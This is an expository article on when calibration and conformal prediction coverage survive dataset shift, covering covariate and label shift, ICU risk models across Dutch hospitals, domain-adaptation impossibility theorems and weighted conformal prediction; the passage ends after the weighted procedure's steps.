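# Uncertainty estimates under dataset shift: what learning can guarantee with and without causal structure

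## The question and the concepts it needs

Many predictive models produce uncertainty estimates with their predictions. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a model that predicts a number can also give a range. Developers usually check these estimates on held-out data that resemble the training data, but people then rely on them in another hospital, another region or a later year. The source is the distribution that supplies the labelled data, and the target is the distribution on which people use the model. Dataset shift is any difference between source and target in the distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. The question is when an estimate that was right on the source stays right on the target, and what one has to know or assume about the data to guarantee this.

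When deciding whether a patient can leave intensive care, three Dutch hospitals use a model that estimates the patient's risk of returning there or dying within seven days. Each hospital has a version trained on its own records. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained new versions on the records of 44,837 patients and tested each one in the other hospitals. The model from OLVG, a teaching hospital in Amsterdam, predicted an average risk of 6.8% for OLVG's own patients, and 6.9% of them returned or died. At Amsterdam University Medical Center (AUMC), the same model predicted an average risk of 10.0%, but the observed rate was 5.9%. For AUMC's heart surgery patients, it predicted 8.5%, and the observed rate was 2.2%. These are raw probabilities, because the researchers deliberately skipped the recalibration that they recommend before clinical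 use.

The ranking of patients worsened much less. When one of AUMC's heart surgery patients who returned or died was paired with one who did not, the OLVG model gave the first patient the higher risk about 76% of the time, compared with 77% for AUMC's own model. Doctors at AUMC could therefore have used the OLVG model to decide whom to watch most closely and lost little, but if they had acted whenever the predicted risk passed a fixed level, they would have acted far too often. What would have to be true of the two hospitals for a risk of 80% in one to mean 80% in the other?

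### Calibration and coverage

A model is calibrated when the outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p. For a model f with inputs X and an outcome Y coded as 1 or 0, this means E[Y | f(X)] = f(X). Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain why calibration matters in medicine in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. If a clinic suggests a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies. They also find that calibration is typically more vulnerable than ranking to a change of place or time.

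Calibration is a property of an average, so it depends on which cases are averaged. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for two kinds of patient whose true risks are 10% and 30%. The model is calibrated if both kinds are equally common. If the high-risk kind makes up nine tenths of the patients, their average risk is 28%, although the risk for each kind is unchanged. Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Dam and colleagues tested the model from Maasstad Ziekenhuis (MSZ), a Rotterdam hospital, at AUMC, where it predicted 6.8% on average, close to the observed 5.9%. But it predicted 6.0% for heart surgery patients, of whom 2.2% returned or died, and 7.6% for everyone else, of whom 9.2% did.

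Poor calibration at a new site is evidence of shift only if the model was well calibrated at its original site. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* took models developed on two surgical databases and tested each on the other database. The calibration slopes were 0.28 and 0.49, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean the predicted risks are too extreme. However, the slopes were already 0.35 and 0.40 when the models were tested within their own databases.

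Calibration is hard to certify even without shift. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between f(X) and the true frequency of the outcome among cases with that value of f(X). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that when a model's probabilities vary continuously, no sample size yields a useful upper bound on this error that holds for every distribution. Almost no two cases share a predicted probability, so the data contain no frequency to compare it with. Analysts therefore sort cases into bins. The binned error can be measured well, but in one of the textbook's examples it is close to zero while the unbinned error is one half.

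Coverage is the corresponding goal for models that return a set or interval C(X) instead of a probability. It is the probability that the set contains the true outcome, P(Y ∈ C(X)), averaged over inputs. A finite sample is enough to guarantee coverage, with no assumptions about the model and only weak ones about the data.

### How split conformal prediction reaches 90%

Conformal prediction sizes prediction sets from a model's errors on held-out data. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps to reach coverage of 1 − α, with α = 0.1 for 90%:

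1. Fit a model f on one part of the source data.
2. On n further source cases, compute a score that is large where the model does badly. For a numerical outcome the common choice is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. It serves as the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, return every value y whose score is at most q. With the error as the score, the result is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

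The proof comes from ranking the new case's score together with the other 99. If the new case is no different in kind from the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. The interval contains the true outcome exactly when this happens. (Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.) The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes large errors, which give a large q and wide intervals that still cover 90%. A very small sample also widens the intervals. With eight or fewer held-out cases, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the method returns the whole range of possible values.

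Cases are "no different in kind" if they are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains intuitively that exchangeability lets an assessment of the model on the held-out sample carry over to future cases. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which brings the method to radiotherapy planning, relies on the same condition for its guarantee. It stresses that the 90% is an average over both the held-out data and the new cases, so it is not guaranteed for any one patient.

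Dataset shift breaks exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the resulting failure using two groups of cases, one of which has larger errors. As an invented example, suppose the model's errors are below 1 for every routine case and above 1 for every complicated case, and 90% of source cases are routine. The threshold is then about 1, and the intervals cover 90% of source cases, including all of the routine ones and none of the complicated ones. If half the target cases are complicated, coverage falls to 50%, even though only the sizes of the groups have changed. Giving the complicated cases more weight when setting the threshold would restore coverage, provided that the new proportions are known.

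### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcome factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Each common type of shift is a statement about which factor changes and which stays put.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, trace the idea to Shimodaira (2000). For example, a medical practice in a retirement town sees more frail patients than one near a university, but patients in the same state of health today may have the same risk of a hospital stay next year at both practices.

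Label shift changes P(Y) but leaves P(X|Y) the same. The standard example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without flu do. If 5% of a clinic's visitors have flu, a visitor with a fever has flu with probability 32%. If 30% have flu, that probability rises to 79%. Hospitals do differ in P(Y) by amounts of this order. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere.

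In the flu example, the odds of disease rise by the same factor, about eight, whatever the symptoms. After a pure label shift, a model's odds are therefore wrong by the same factor for every case. *Observational cohort study with internal and external validation of a predictive tool* reports nearly this pattern of error for a score that predicts whether a child in the emergency department needs admission. At two other sites, the score predicted 2.7 and 2.3 times as many admissions as took place, but its calibration slopes were close to 1 and it ranked children almost as well as where it was developed. The pattern does not identify its cause, since doctors at those sites may have seen fewer sick children or may have been less likely to admit equally sick ones.

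In a conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes. Sontag's *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, gives an example from diabetes diagnosis. In 1997 the fasting blood sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes fell from 140 to 126 milligrams per decilitre, so the label for a patient with a reading of 130 changed from negative to positive, although the patient had not changed. New treatments also change P(Y|X) for models that predict the course of a disease.

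These definitions overlap. Label shift usually alters P(Y|X), as the fever example shows, and so causes a very restricted form of conditional shift. The exception, noted in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is when the inputs fully determine the outcome, so that P(Y|X) stays fixed even if the outcome causes the inputs. Label shift and covariate shift can also occur one after the other. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the wider family of shifts in which the ratio of target to source density is a function of x times a function of y, and proves that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. Names also vary. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls label shift "prior probability shift" and lists "concept shift", a common name for conditional shift, as a further type.

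### Three requirements

Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between the source and the target, but P(Y|X) is assumed to stay the same. Inputs from the target can reveal the change in P(X), but they come without outcomes, so they can't confirm that P(Y|X) is unchanged. Sontag calls the general task of learning from one distribution and doing well on another "not well-posed" without further assumptions or information about the target. The assumption that P(Y|X) is unchanged is usually justified causally, on the grounds that P(Y|X) describes a mechanism by which X produces Y and that this mechanism works the same way in both places. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) derives both standard assumptions from this view, covariate shift where the inputs cause the outcome and label shift where the outcome causes the inputs. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012)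 gives handwriting as an example of an outcome causing the inputs: a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image from which a classifier must recover it.

A guarantee for the target can fail even if P(Y|X) is unchanged. Writers often use "covariate shift" to cover three separate requirements, and an unchanged P(Y|X) is only one of them.

Overlap means that every region of inputs that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. MSZ performs no heart surgery, so many AUMC patients resemble no one in its records, and a model trained on those records can only extrapolate to them. Adil and Błasiok note that if source and target inputs are disjoint, it is impossible to estimate even the average outcome in the target, no matter how precisely both input distributions are known.

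An unchanged relation means that P(Y|X) is the same in source and target. Data can test this only where the source and target inputs overlap. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual measures of change in P(Y|X), which compare the two distributions at the same x, are ill-defined where the inputs do not coincide. Its own measure compares them at different points, pairing source and target inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible.

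A change in the inputs is measurable if one can estimate the likelihood ratio w(x), the target density of x divided by its source density. A hospital that wants a guarantee for next year may be right to expect overlap and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes, but it cannot estimate w(x) because it has no inputs from next year.

Sontag states a theorem that, given overlap, an unchanged relation and unlimited source data, a sufficiently flexible method reaches the lowest target error that any predictor could reach. The method doesn't need to know w(x), because it learns P(Y|X) correctly at every input that matters. Real samples are finite and real models are often too simple to fit well everywhere, so it matters where they fit well. In that case, w(x) is useful both for training and for setting the conformal threshold.

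Different kinds of data bear on different requirements:

| Data at hand | Overlap | Unchanged relation | Change in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled source | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| The same, with unlabelled target inputs | Reveals large gaps, may miss rare regions | No evidence | Permits an estimate of w(x) |
| The same, with target labels too | As above | Permits a direct test, where the labelled cases lie | As above |
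| Several labelled source domains | Widens the range of source inputs | Shows whether the relation held among those domains | Shows how inputs varied among those domains |

A domain here is one setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a year.

Unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain and provide a good deal of information about a shift. Comparing averages is a start, but two distributions can have the same averages and still differ. A stronger check is to train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. Sontag shows one that separated 2013 wound-care records from earlier ones with an area under the curve of 0.98, where random guessing gives 0.5. This indicates a large change and probably little overlap. The same classifier can be used to measure the change through w(x). If it was trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs and gives probability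 c(x) that x comes from the target, then w(x) equals c(x)/(1 − c(x)), as Adil and Błasiok describe.

Dam and colleagues also used only inputs, without outcomes, to build a detector for each hospital that scores how unusual a patient looks compared with that hospital's records. On OLVG's patients, the scores from the MSZ and OLVG detectors correlated at only 0.48. Without the heart surgery patients, the correlation rose to 0.87, so the disagreement came largely from those patients.

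Target labels are the only direct evidence on whether the relation changed, and they are slow to collect. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model at a new site requires at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. At AUMC's rate of 5.9%, this means following roughly 1,700 to 3,400 discharged patients. Training on several source domains is a weaker substitute. Dam and colleagues pooled data from OLVG and MSZ, but the pooled model still predicted a rate of 6.8% for AUMC's heart surgery patients, three times the observed rate.

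OLVG does perform heart surgery, so no such obvious gap explains its model's error at AUMC. The model predicted a higher average risk for AUMC's heart patients (8.5%) than for OLVG's (4.7%), so the inputs must differ. Yet a smaller share of AUMC's patients returned or died (2.2% against 4.3%). Either the relation between inputs and outcome also differs, or the model fits badly for inputs that are rare at OLVG and common at AUMC, and we cannot tell which from these averages.

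### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A structural causal model adds an equation, or mechanism, for each variable, which states how its direct causes and a noise term produce it. An intervention replaces one or more of these mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. In these terms, a shift between hospitals is an intervention on some of the mechanisms. Sontag gives a graph for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In it, demographics affect who develops sepsis, and demographics and sepsis both affect vital signs and whether a doctor orders a laboratory test. The order and the disease together determine the recorded result. If a second hospital orders tests more freely, only the mechanism for ordering changes. The probability of sepsis given demographics and vital signs is then the same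 in both hospitals, but it differs between them if we also condition on a test having been ordered. Someone who knows the graph and which mechanism changed can work this out without data from the second hospital.

A learner "without causal structure" knows neither which variables cause which nor which mechanisms change between source and target. A method that assumes covariate shift is an intermediate case, because it assumes one consequence of a causal account, that P(Y|X) stays the same, without the causal graph that would justify it.

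## Proofs that some guarantees are impossible

A hospital with unlimited labelled source data and unlimited inputs from the target still cannot work out how accurate an arbitrary classifier will be on the target if it has no target outcomes and makes no assumption about how source and target relate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the available information determines the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if it leaves a single possibility for the target's P(Y|X).

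One direction of the proof is immediate, because P(Y|X) and the target inputs together determine accuracy. For the other direction, suppose that the target's P(Y = 1|X = x) could be either p(x) or p′(x), and that these functions differ for some target inputs. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever p is larger and 1 wherever p′ is larger makes more errors if p is correct than if p′ is, and the two error rates differ by the average of |p(x) − p′(x)| over the target inputs. Collecting more data of the same kind can't reveal which function is correct, because both fit all of it. So no method of estimating accuracy without target labels works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own method, although its estimates are good on many benchmarks.

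### Two targets with the same inputs

As an example of what this means for calibration, let X and Y each be 0 or 1. P(X = 1) is 0.5 in the source and 0.65 in the target. In the source, P(Y = 1|X) is 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1.

Under covariate shift, the probabilities are still 0.2 and 0.8. Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, so X is 1 in 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones. The share π of positive cases must then satisfy 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.65, so π = 0.75. By Bayes' rule, P(Y = 1|X = 1) is 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.65 = 0.92, and P(Y = 1|X = 0) is 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.35 = 0.43.

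| In the target | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1) when X = 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| P(Y = 1) when X = 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| P(Y = 1) overall | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of predicting Y = X | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always predicting 1 | 59% | 75% |

Predicting that Y equals X is the best rule in the source and in both targets, and it is right 80% of the time in all three. Someone who knew only that the shift was either covariate shift or label shift would therefore know this rule's accuracy exactly, but not whether the source model's probabilities were calibrated. They are calibrated under covariate shift, but under label shift both are too low, by 16 percentage points on average. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 30% should treat patients with X = 0 under label shift but not under covariate shift.

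So the available information can determine accuracy but not calibration. For a rule that applies a threshold to the model's own probabilities f(X), information that determines calibration also determines accuracy, because E[Y | f(X)] and the target inputs together determine how often the rule is right. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns all classifiers at once. For example, the accuracy of always predicting 1 depends on the kind of shift.

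Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with a similar pair of targets. Each class has normally distributed inputs with its own mean, and the share of class 0 changes from α in the source to β in the target. They state that the error under covariate shift differs from the error under label shift for every classifier. That is too strong, and it comes from a wrong sign in one term of the published calculation. With the sign corrected, the difference between the two errors is

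(α − β) × [∫ g(x) dx where f predicts 1 − ∫ g(x) dx where f predicts 0], with g(x) = φ₀(x) φ₁(x) / p(x).

Here φ₀ and φ₁ are the input densities of the two classes and p is the source density. The difference is zero for any classifier where g has the same integral over the region predicted 0 as over the region predicted 1. If the classes are equally common in the source, g is symmetric about the midpoint between the class means, so a threshold at the midpoint, which is again the best classifier for the source, has the same error under both kinds of shift. If the classes are not equally common, some other threshold makes the two integrals equal. The theorem still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose errors differ, such as the one that always predicts 1.

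Causal knowledge removes this impossibility. Covariate shift fits cases where X causes Y, and label shift fits cases where Y causes X, but one also has to know which mechanism changed. Given both facts, P(Y|X) in the target has only one possible value at each input, provided that there is overlap under covariate shift, or that the classes have different input distributions under label shift.

Target inputs can occasionally replace part of this knowledge. In the example, a label shift can only produce a target population in which between 20% and 80% of cases have X = 1, so a share of 90% would rule out label shift. No share could rule out covariate shift, because the source's P(Y|X) is compatible with any distribution of inputs that the source covers. Target labels are more informative, and about a hundred labelled cases would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 59% from one of 75%.

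### Covariate shift does not make the target learnable

If causal knowledge does establish that P(Y|X) is unchanged, one might expect learning to succeed. The theory of domain adaptation studies this problem. A learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, and has to produce a classifier whose target error is close to the lowest in some class H, such as all linear classifiers. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard bound for any classifier h in H:

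target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ.

The divergence d is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any region of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree, and unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H achieves. It is small if some classifier in H does well on both source and target, but confirming this requires target labels.

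If d and λ are both small, a learner can simply train on the source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask whether covariate shift could take the place of either condition. They prove that it cannot:

- Covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice if d may be large.
- Covariate shift and a small d do not suffice if λ may be large.

In both cases, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some target meets the two conditions, yet with probability at least one half the learner's error on it is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

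The proof of the second theorem uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source consists of the odd points, all with the label 0, and the target consists of the even points. H contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so d is at most 1/1000. Because no point occurs in both source and target, the covariate shift assumption does not restrict the labels of the even points. They may all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner gets the same data either way. Whatever classifier it returns, the error rates on the target in the two cases add up to 1, so one of them is at least one half, even though H contains a perfect rule for the target in each case.

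The same construction applies to learners that predict probabilities. An average prediction of 0.3 on the target is off by 0.3 if all labels are 0 and by 0.7 if all are 1, so the two errors again add up to 1.

A common remedy is to reweight the source cases so that their inputs resemble those of the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that this can help or harm, and that the learner's data are not enough to determine which. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere, while all target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold rule for the source cuts at 0.7 and predicts 0 for every target case. After reweighting, only the source cases above 0.9 count, so the learner predicts 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The second case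 violates covariate shift because source and target give the same inputs different labels, but the violation disappears if their inputs occupy alternating points above 0.9, as in the proof of the first theorem.

Another remedy is to make d small by learning a representation of the inputs that has the same distribution in source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) proves that a classifier using only such a representation must make errors when the outcome is more common in one place than in the other, because it predicts a positive outcome equally often in both. In the ovarian tumour study mentioned earlier, the malignancy rates at oncology centres and elsewhere differed by 16 percentage points, so such a classifier's error rates in the two settings would add up to at least 16 percentage points.

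The alternating points violate overlap, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the result still holds if every missing point has a tiny probability in the source. This is correct for any given sample size, because the probability can be so small that the sample will almost certainly miss those points. But once the probabilities are fixed, a large enough sample will contain every point. When overlap holds, the theorems therefore become results about how much data the learner needs.

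### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that learning can require far too much data even under generous assumptions. P(Y|X) is unchanged, and every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. The learner also knows a very simple class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. The class has a VC dimension of 1, which means that it can label one input in every possible way, but no set of two. With labelled target data, the sample size needed to learn such a class would not depend on the number of possible inputs, |X|.

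Without target labels it does. Ben-David's slides state the bound: no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if it has fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

source and target cases in total. Consider patient records with 40 yes-or-no features, which allow about a trillion different inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner needs more than 800,000 cases. With 100 such features it needs almost 10¹⁵.

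This is because small samples from a large set rarely contain the same input twice. As Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out, if no input appears in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift, so the assumption doesn't help the learner even when it is true. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings where samples not much larger than the bound are enough. Most of the data can then be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the labelled source sample can be of ordinary size.

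Stronger assumptions about the outcome remove the dependence on |X|, and Ben-David's slides give two. The first is that the learner knows a simple class containing a perfect classifier for the source. It can then reach a very low source error, and the target error is at most the source error divided by C, the smallest ratio of source to target probability at any input. If C is one half, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%, and the learner needs no target data. The guarantee is of little use when the outcome is noisy, because if the best possible source error is 20%, the same C only guarantees a target error of at most 40%.

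The second assumption is that nearby inputs usually have similar outcomes. This limits the error from giving each target case the label of its nearest source case, but with many features the limit falls slowly as source cases are added. In the slides' bound, the part that depends on the number m of source cases shrinks as m^(−1/(k + 1)) for k features. With 10 features, halving that part takes about 2,000 times as many source cases.

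These theorems already assume covariate shift, so a causal graph showing that the mechanism for Y is unchanged adds nothing. A graph can help, however, by showing that most features are not needed to predict the outcome. If 30 of the 40 features are irrelevant once the other 10 are known, the number of relevant inputs falls from about a trillion to 1,024, and the lower bound falls to about 25 cases.

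Target labels also help. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists seven papers with results on the hardness of domain adaptation. Five contain impossibility results, all for learners without target labels. The other two allow target labels and show how many a learner needs.

### Regions with no source data

Without overlap, no finite prediction interval has a coverage guarantee that holds for every possible P(Y|X). Suppose that some region of inputs E occurs in the target but never in the source. A method must base its intervals for inputs in E on cases outside E, so the intervals can't reflect how outcomes behave inside E. If an interval has length at most L, outcomes in E could be spread evenly over a range 1,000 times as long. This is compatible with covariate shift and with all the data, and the interval would then contain the outcome at most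 once in 1,000 cases. The same argument works for every L. A classifier's prediction set has the same problem, because the true class could always be one that the set leaves out, so only a set containing every class is safe.

A method can still guarantee coverage averaged over the whole target when the gap is small. If E makes up 5% of target cases, a method that covers 94.7% of the others reaches about 90% overall even if it misses every case in E. The method needs to know the size of E, which can be estimated from unlabelled target inputs. When the gap is large, covering the other cases is not enough. The averages that Dam and colleagues report imply that just under half of AUMC's patients were heart surgery patients, and MSZ's records contain none. If heart surgery is treated as a separate region, prediction sets based on MSZ's records can guarantee average coverage of only a little over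 50% at AUMC, unless they give the useless answer "either outcome" for heart surgery patients.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes gaps like this as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, and notes that reweighting does not apply there, since the gaps contain no source cases to weight.

Causal knowledge closes the gap only in some cases. Knowing that the mechanism is unchanged is not enough by itself, because nobody has observed the mechanism in E. A full structural causal model would be enough if its equations were known to hold in E, as physical laws might. A causal graph is enough in one special case, when the gap concerns a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome given the other features. For example, if the target hospital uses a brand of monitor that never occurs in the source, and the brand affects neither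 the patients nor the recorded values, dropping it from the inputs restores overlap. Non-causal assumptions can also help, such as a known maximum for the outcome or a limit on how fast it changes with the inputs.

### Coverage at every single input

Coverage at each input separately would be a very useful property. It requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

A method with this property on the source would keep its coverage under any covariate shift with overlap, because target coverage is the average of the coverage at each input, taken over the target inputs. The method would not require measuring how the inputs changed.

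Unfortunately, no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions when the inputs are continuous, even without any shift. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that such a method must return infinitely long intervals. The underlying difficulty is again missing data, since a finite sample almost never contains a second case with exactly the same x. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a version of the proof that proceeds as follows:

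1. Suppose that a method has the guarantee, but that for some distribution and some set of inputs it returns intervals no longer than L more than a fraction α of the time.
2. Choose a region E within that set which is so rare that the training sample will probably miss it. A sample of 1,000 cases misses a region of probability 1 in 100,000 about 99% of the time.
3. Change the distribution inside E only, so that outcomes there are spread over a range far longer than L.
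4. The training data look almost exactly as before, so the method still returns short intervals in E more than a fraction α of the time. Nearly all of these miss the outcome. Coverage in E is therefore below 1 − α, which contradicts the guarantee.

If a method guarantees 1 − α coverage at every input for any data distribution, its interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input. In classification, its prediction set includes each class with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten classes and a 90% guarantee, the set contains at least nine classes on average. These bounds can't be improved, because a method that returns every possible outcome 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise has 90% coverage at every input.

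*Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) cites a proof by Barber (2020) that, when inputs never repeat, a confidence interval for P(Y = 1|X) that is valid for every distribution does not shrink to zero length as the sample grows. Because each input is seen only once, the data cannot distinguish outcomes that are a coin toss at every input from outcomes that are certain at every input but vary irregularly between inputs. A model can therefore be calibrated on average even though no one can certify an individual patient's risk.

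The usual kind of causal knowledge doesn't remove this impossibility, because the theorem already assumes no shift and a causal graph doesn't specify the shape of P(Y|X). Assumptions about that shape make stronger guarantees possible. Vovk cites prediction sets that achieve coverage at every input under a linear model with normally distributed errors. Lei and Wasserman construct intervals that approach such coverage as the sample grows, if the distribution is smooth enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to an input that has positive probability, since one can collect enough cases with exactly that input.

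### Weaker forms of the guarantee

By the same reasoning, a method can still guarantee coverage within a group of inputs that has positive probability, without assumptions about P(Y|X), because a large enough sample will contain many members of the group. Lei and Wasserman therefore divide the inputs into cells and guarantee coverage within each one. Vovk does something similar for the two classes of a spam filter. With a single threshold and a target error rate of 5%, the filter's prediction sets missed the true label for 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

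One can also bound the fraction of inputs with poor coverage without knowing which inputs they are. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of 1 − α/δ or more. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. A second bound uses the variance V of coverage across inputs, and replaces 1 − α/δ with 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ). Colombo estimated V on four datasets by averaging over neighbouring inputs. The estimates were between 0.007 and 0.015, but their error is unknown. A V of 0.01 would raise the 50% in this example to 65%. Neither bound contradicts the impossibility theorem. When δ is no larger than α, the first bound guarantees only that coverage is at least zero, so with α = 0.05, 5% of inputs could have no coverage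 at all.

That weakness matters under shift because the target may consist largely of the badly covered inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a guarantee that would prevent this, namely coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the source. A crude way to achieve it is to require coverage of at least 1 − αδ overall. Even if all the misses then fall in one group of size δ, they make up at most a fraction α of that group. For example, 99.5% coverage overall guarantees 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the source.

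Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than raising the overall coverage level. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the intervals about 43% longer. For groups as small as 1%, the required coverage is 99.95%, and the intervals are about 78% longer than at 95%. The increase is larger when the errors have heavier tails.

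This theorem also applies to covariate shift. Coverage in every group of size δ amounts to coverage on every target whose likelihood ratio w(x) never exceeds 1/δ. An analyst who knows only that w(x) is at most 10 has to protect against all such targets, and the crude method is about the best available. If the analyst knows w(x) itself, weighted conformal prediction can adjust the threshold to that one target.

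Between these extremes, the analyst may know which groups matter. Barber and colleagues show that how wide the intervals must be depends on how rich the collection of groups is. Their method finds the threshold for each group containing x and uses the largest. If the VC dimension of the collection is small compared with δn/log²(n), where n is the number of held-out cases, the method's intervals are close to the best of their kind. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is now the whole sample, intervals that meet a slightly stronger form of the guarantee are again no narrower than those of the crude method.

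Causal knowledge helps here because it can restrict the possible shifts. Suppose we know that two hospitals differ only in how many patients they have in each of ten age bands, and that within each band the other inputs and the outcomes have the same distribution at both hospitals. Coverage of 90% within each band then guarantees 90% coverage at the second hospital, whatever its age mix. This requires a separate threshold for each band, based on enough patients from that band at the first hospital.

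## What reweighting can guarantee when only the inputs change

An analyst who knows w(x), not just an upper bound on it, can adjust for the shift directly by importance weighting, which counts each source case w(x) times. If overlap holds and P(Y|X) is unchanged, weighted averages over the source equal averages over the target.

### The importance-weighting identity

Write p for source densities and q for target densities, so that w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Let h(x,y) be any quantity that can be computed for a case, such as 1 if an interval misses the outcome and 0 if it does not. Then

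E_target[h(X,Y)] = ∫∫ h(x,y) q(x) q(y|x) dy dx

= ∫∫ h(x,y) q(x) p(y|x) dy dx

= ∫∫ h(x,y) w(x) p(x) p(y|x) dy dx = E_source[w(X) h(X,Y)].

The second line replaces q(y|x) with p(y|x), which assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged. The third line replaces q(x) with w(x)p(x), which requires overlap, because no finite weight can represent target inputs that never occur in the source. Computing the result from source data also requires w(x).

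If P(Y|X) changes, the identity still holds with the weight w(x) multiplied by q(y|x)/p(y|x). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee for weights of this general kind, but point out that an analyst can rarely estimate them. The main exceptions are covariate shift, where the weight depends only on x, and label shift, where it depends only on y. Under label shift, the weight of a new case depends on its unknown outcome, so the method recomputes the weights for every candidate value of y.

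### Weighted conformal prediction

The identity suggests a way to repair conformal prediction, which is to choose the threshold so that it covers 90% of the weighted source cases. With a finite sample this would be only approximately right. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, make it exact by also including the weight of the new case. The split version of their procedure has five steps:

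1. Fit a model f on one part of the source data, and compute scores on n further source cases, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
2. Compute the weight w(xᵢ) of each held-out case and the weight w(x) of the new case.
3. Divide each weight by the total, w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x). The resulting shares add up to 1.
4. Find the smallest t for which the held-out cases with scores of at most t have a combined share of at least 1 − α. This is the threshold for the new case. If even all n held-out cases have a smaller combined share, the threshold is infinite.
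5. Return every value y whose score is at most the threshold.

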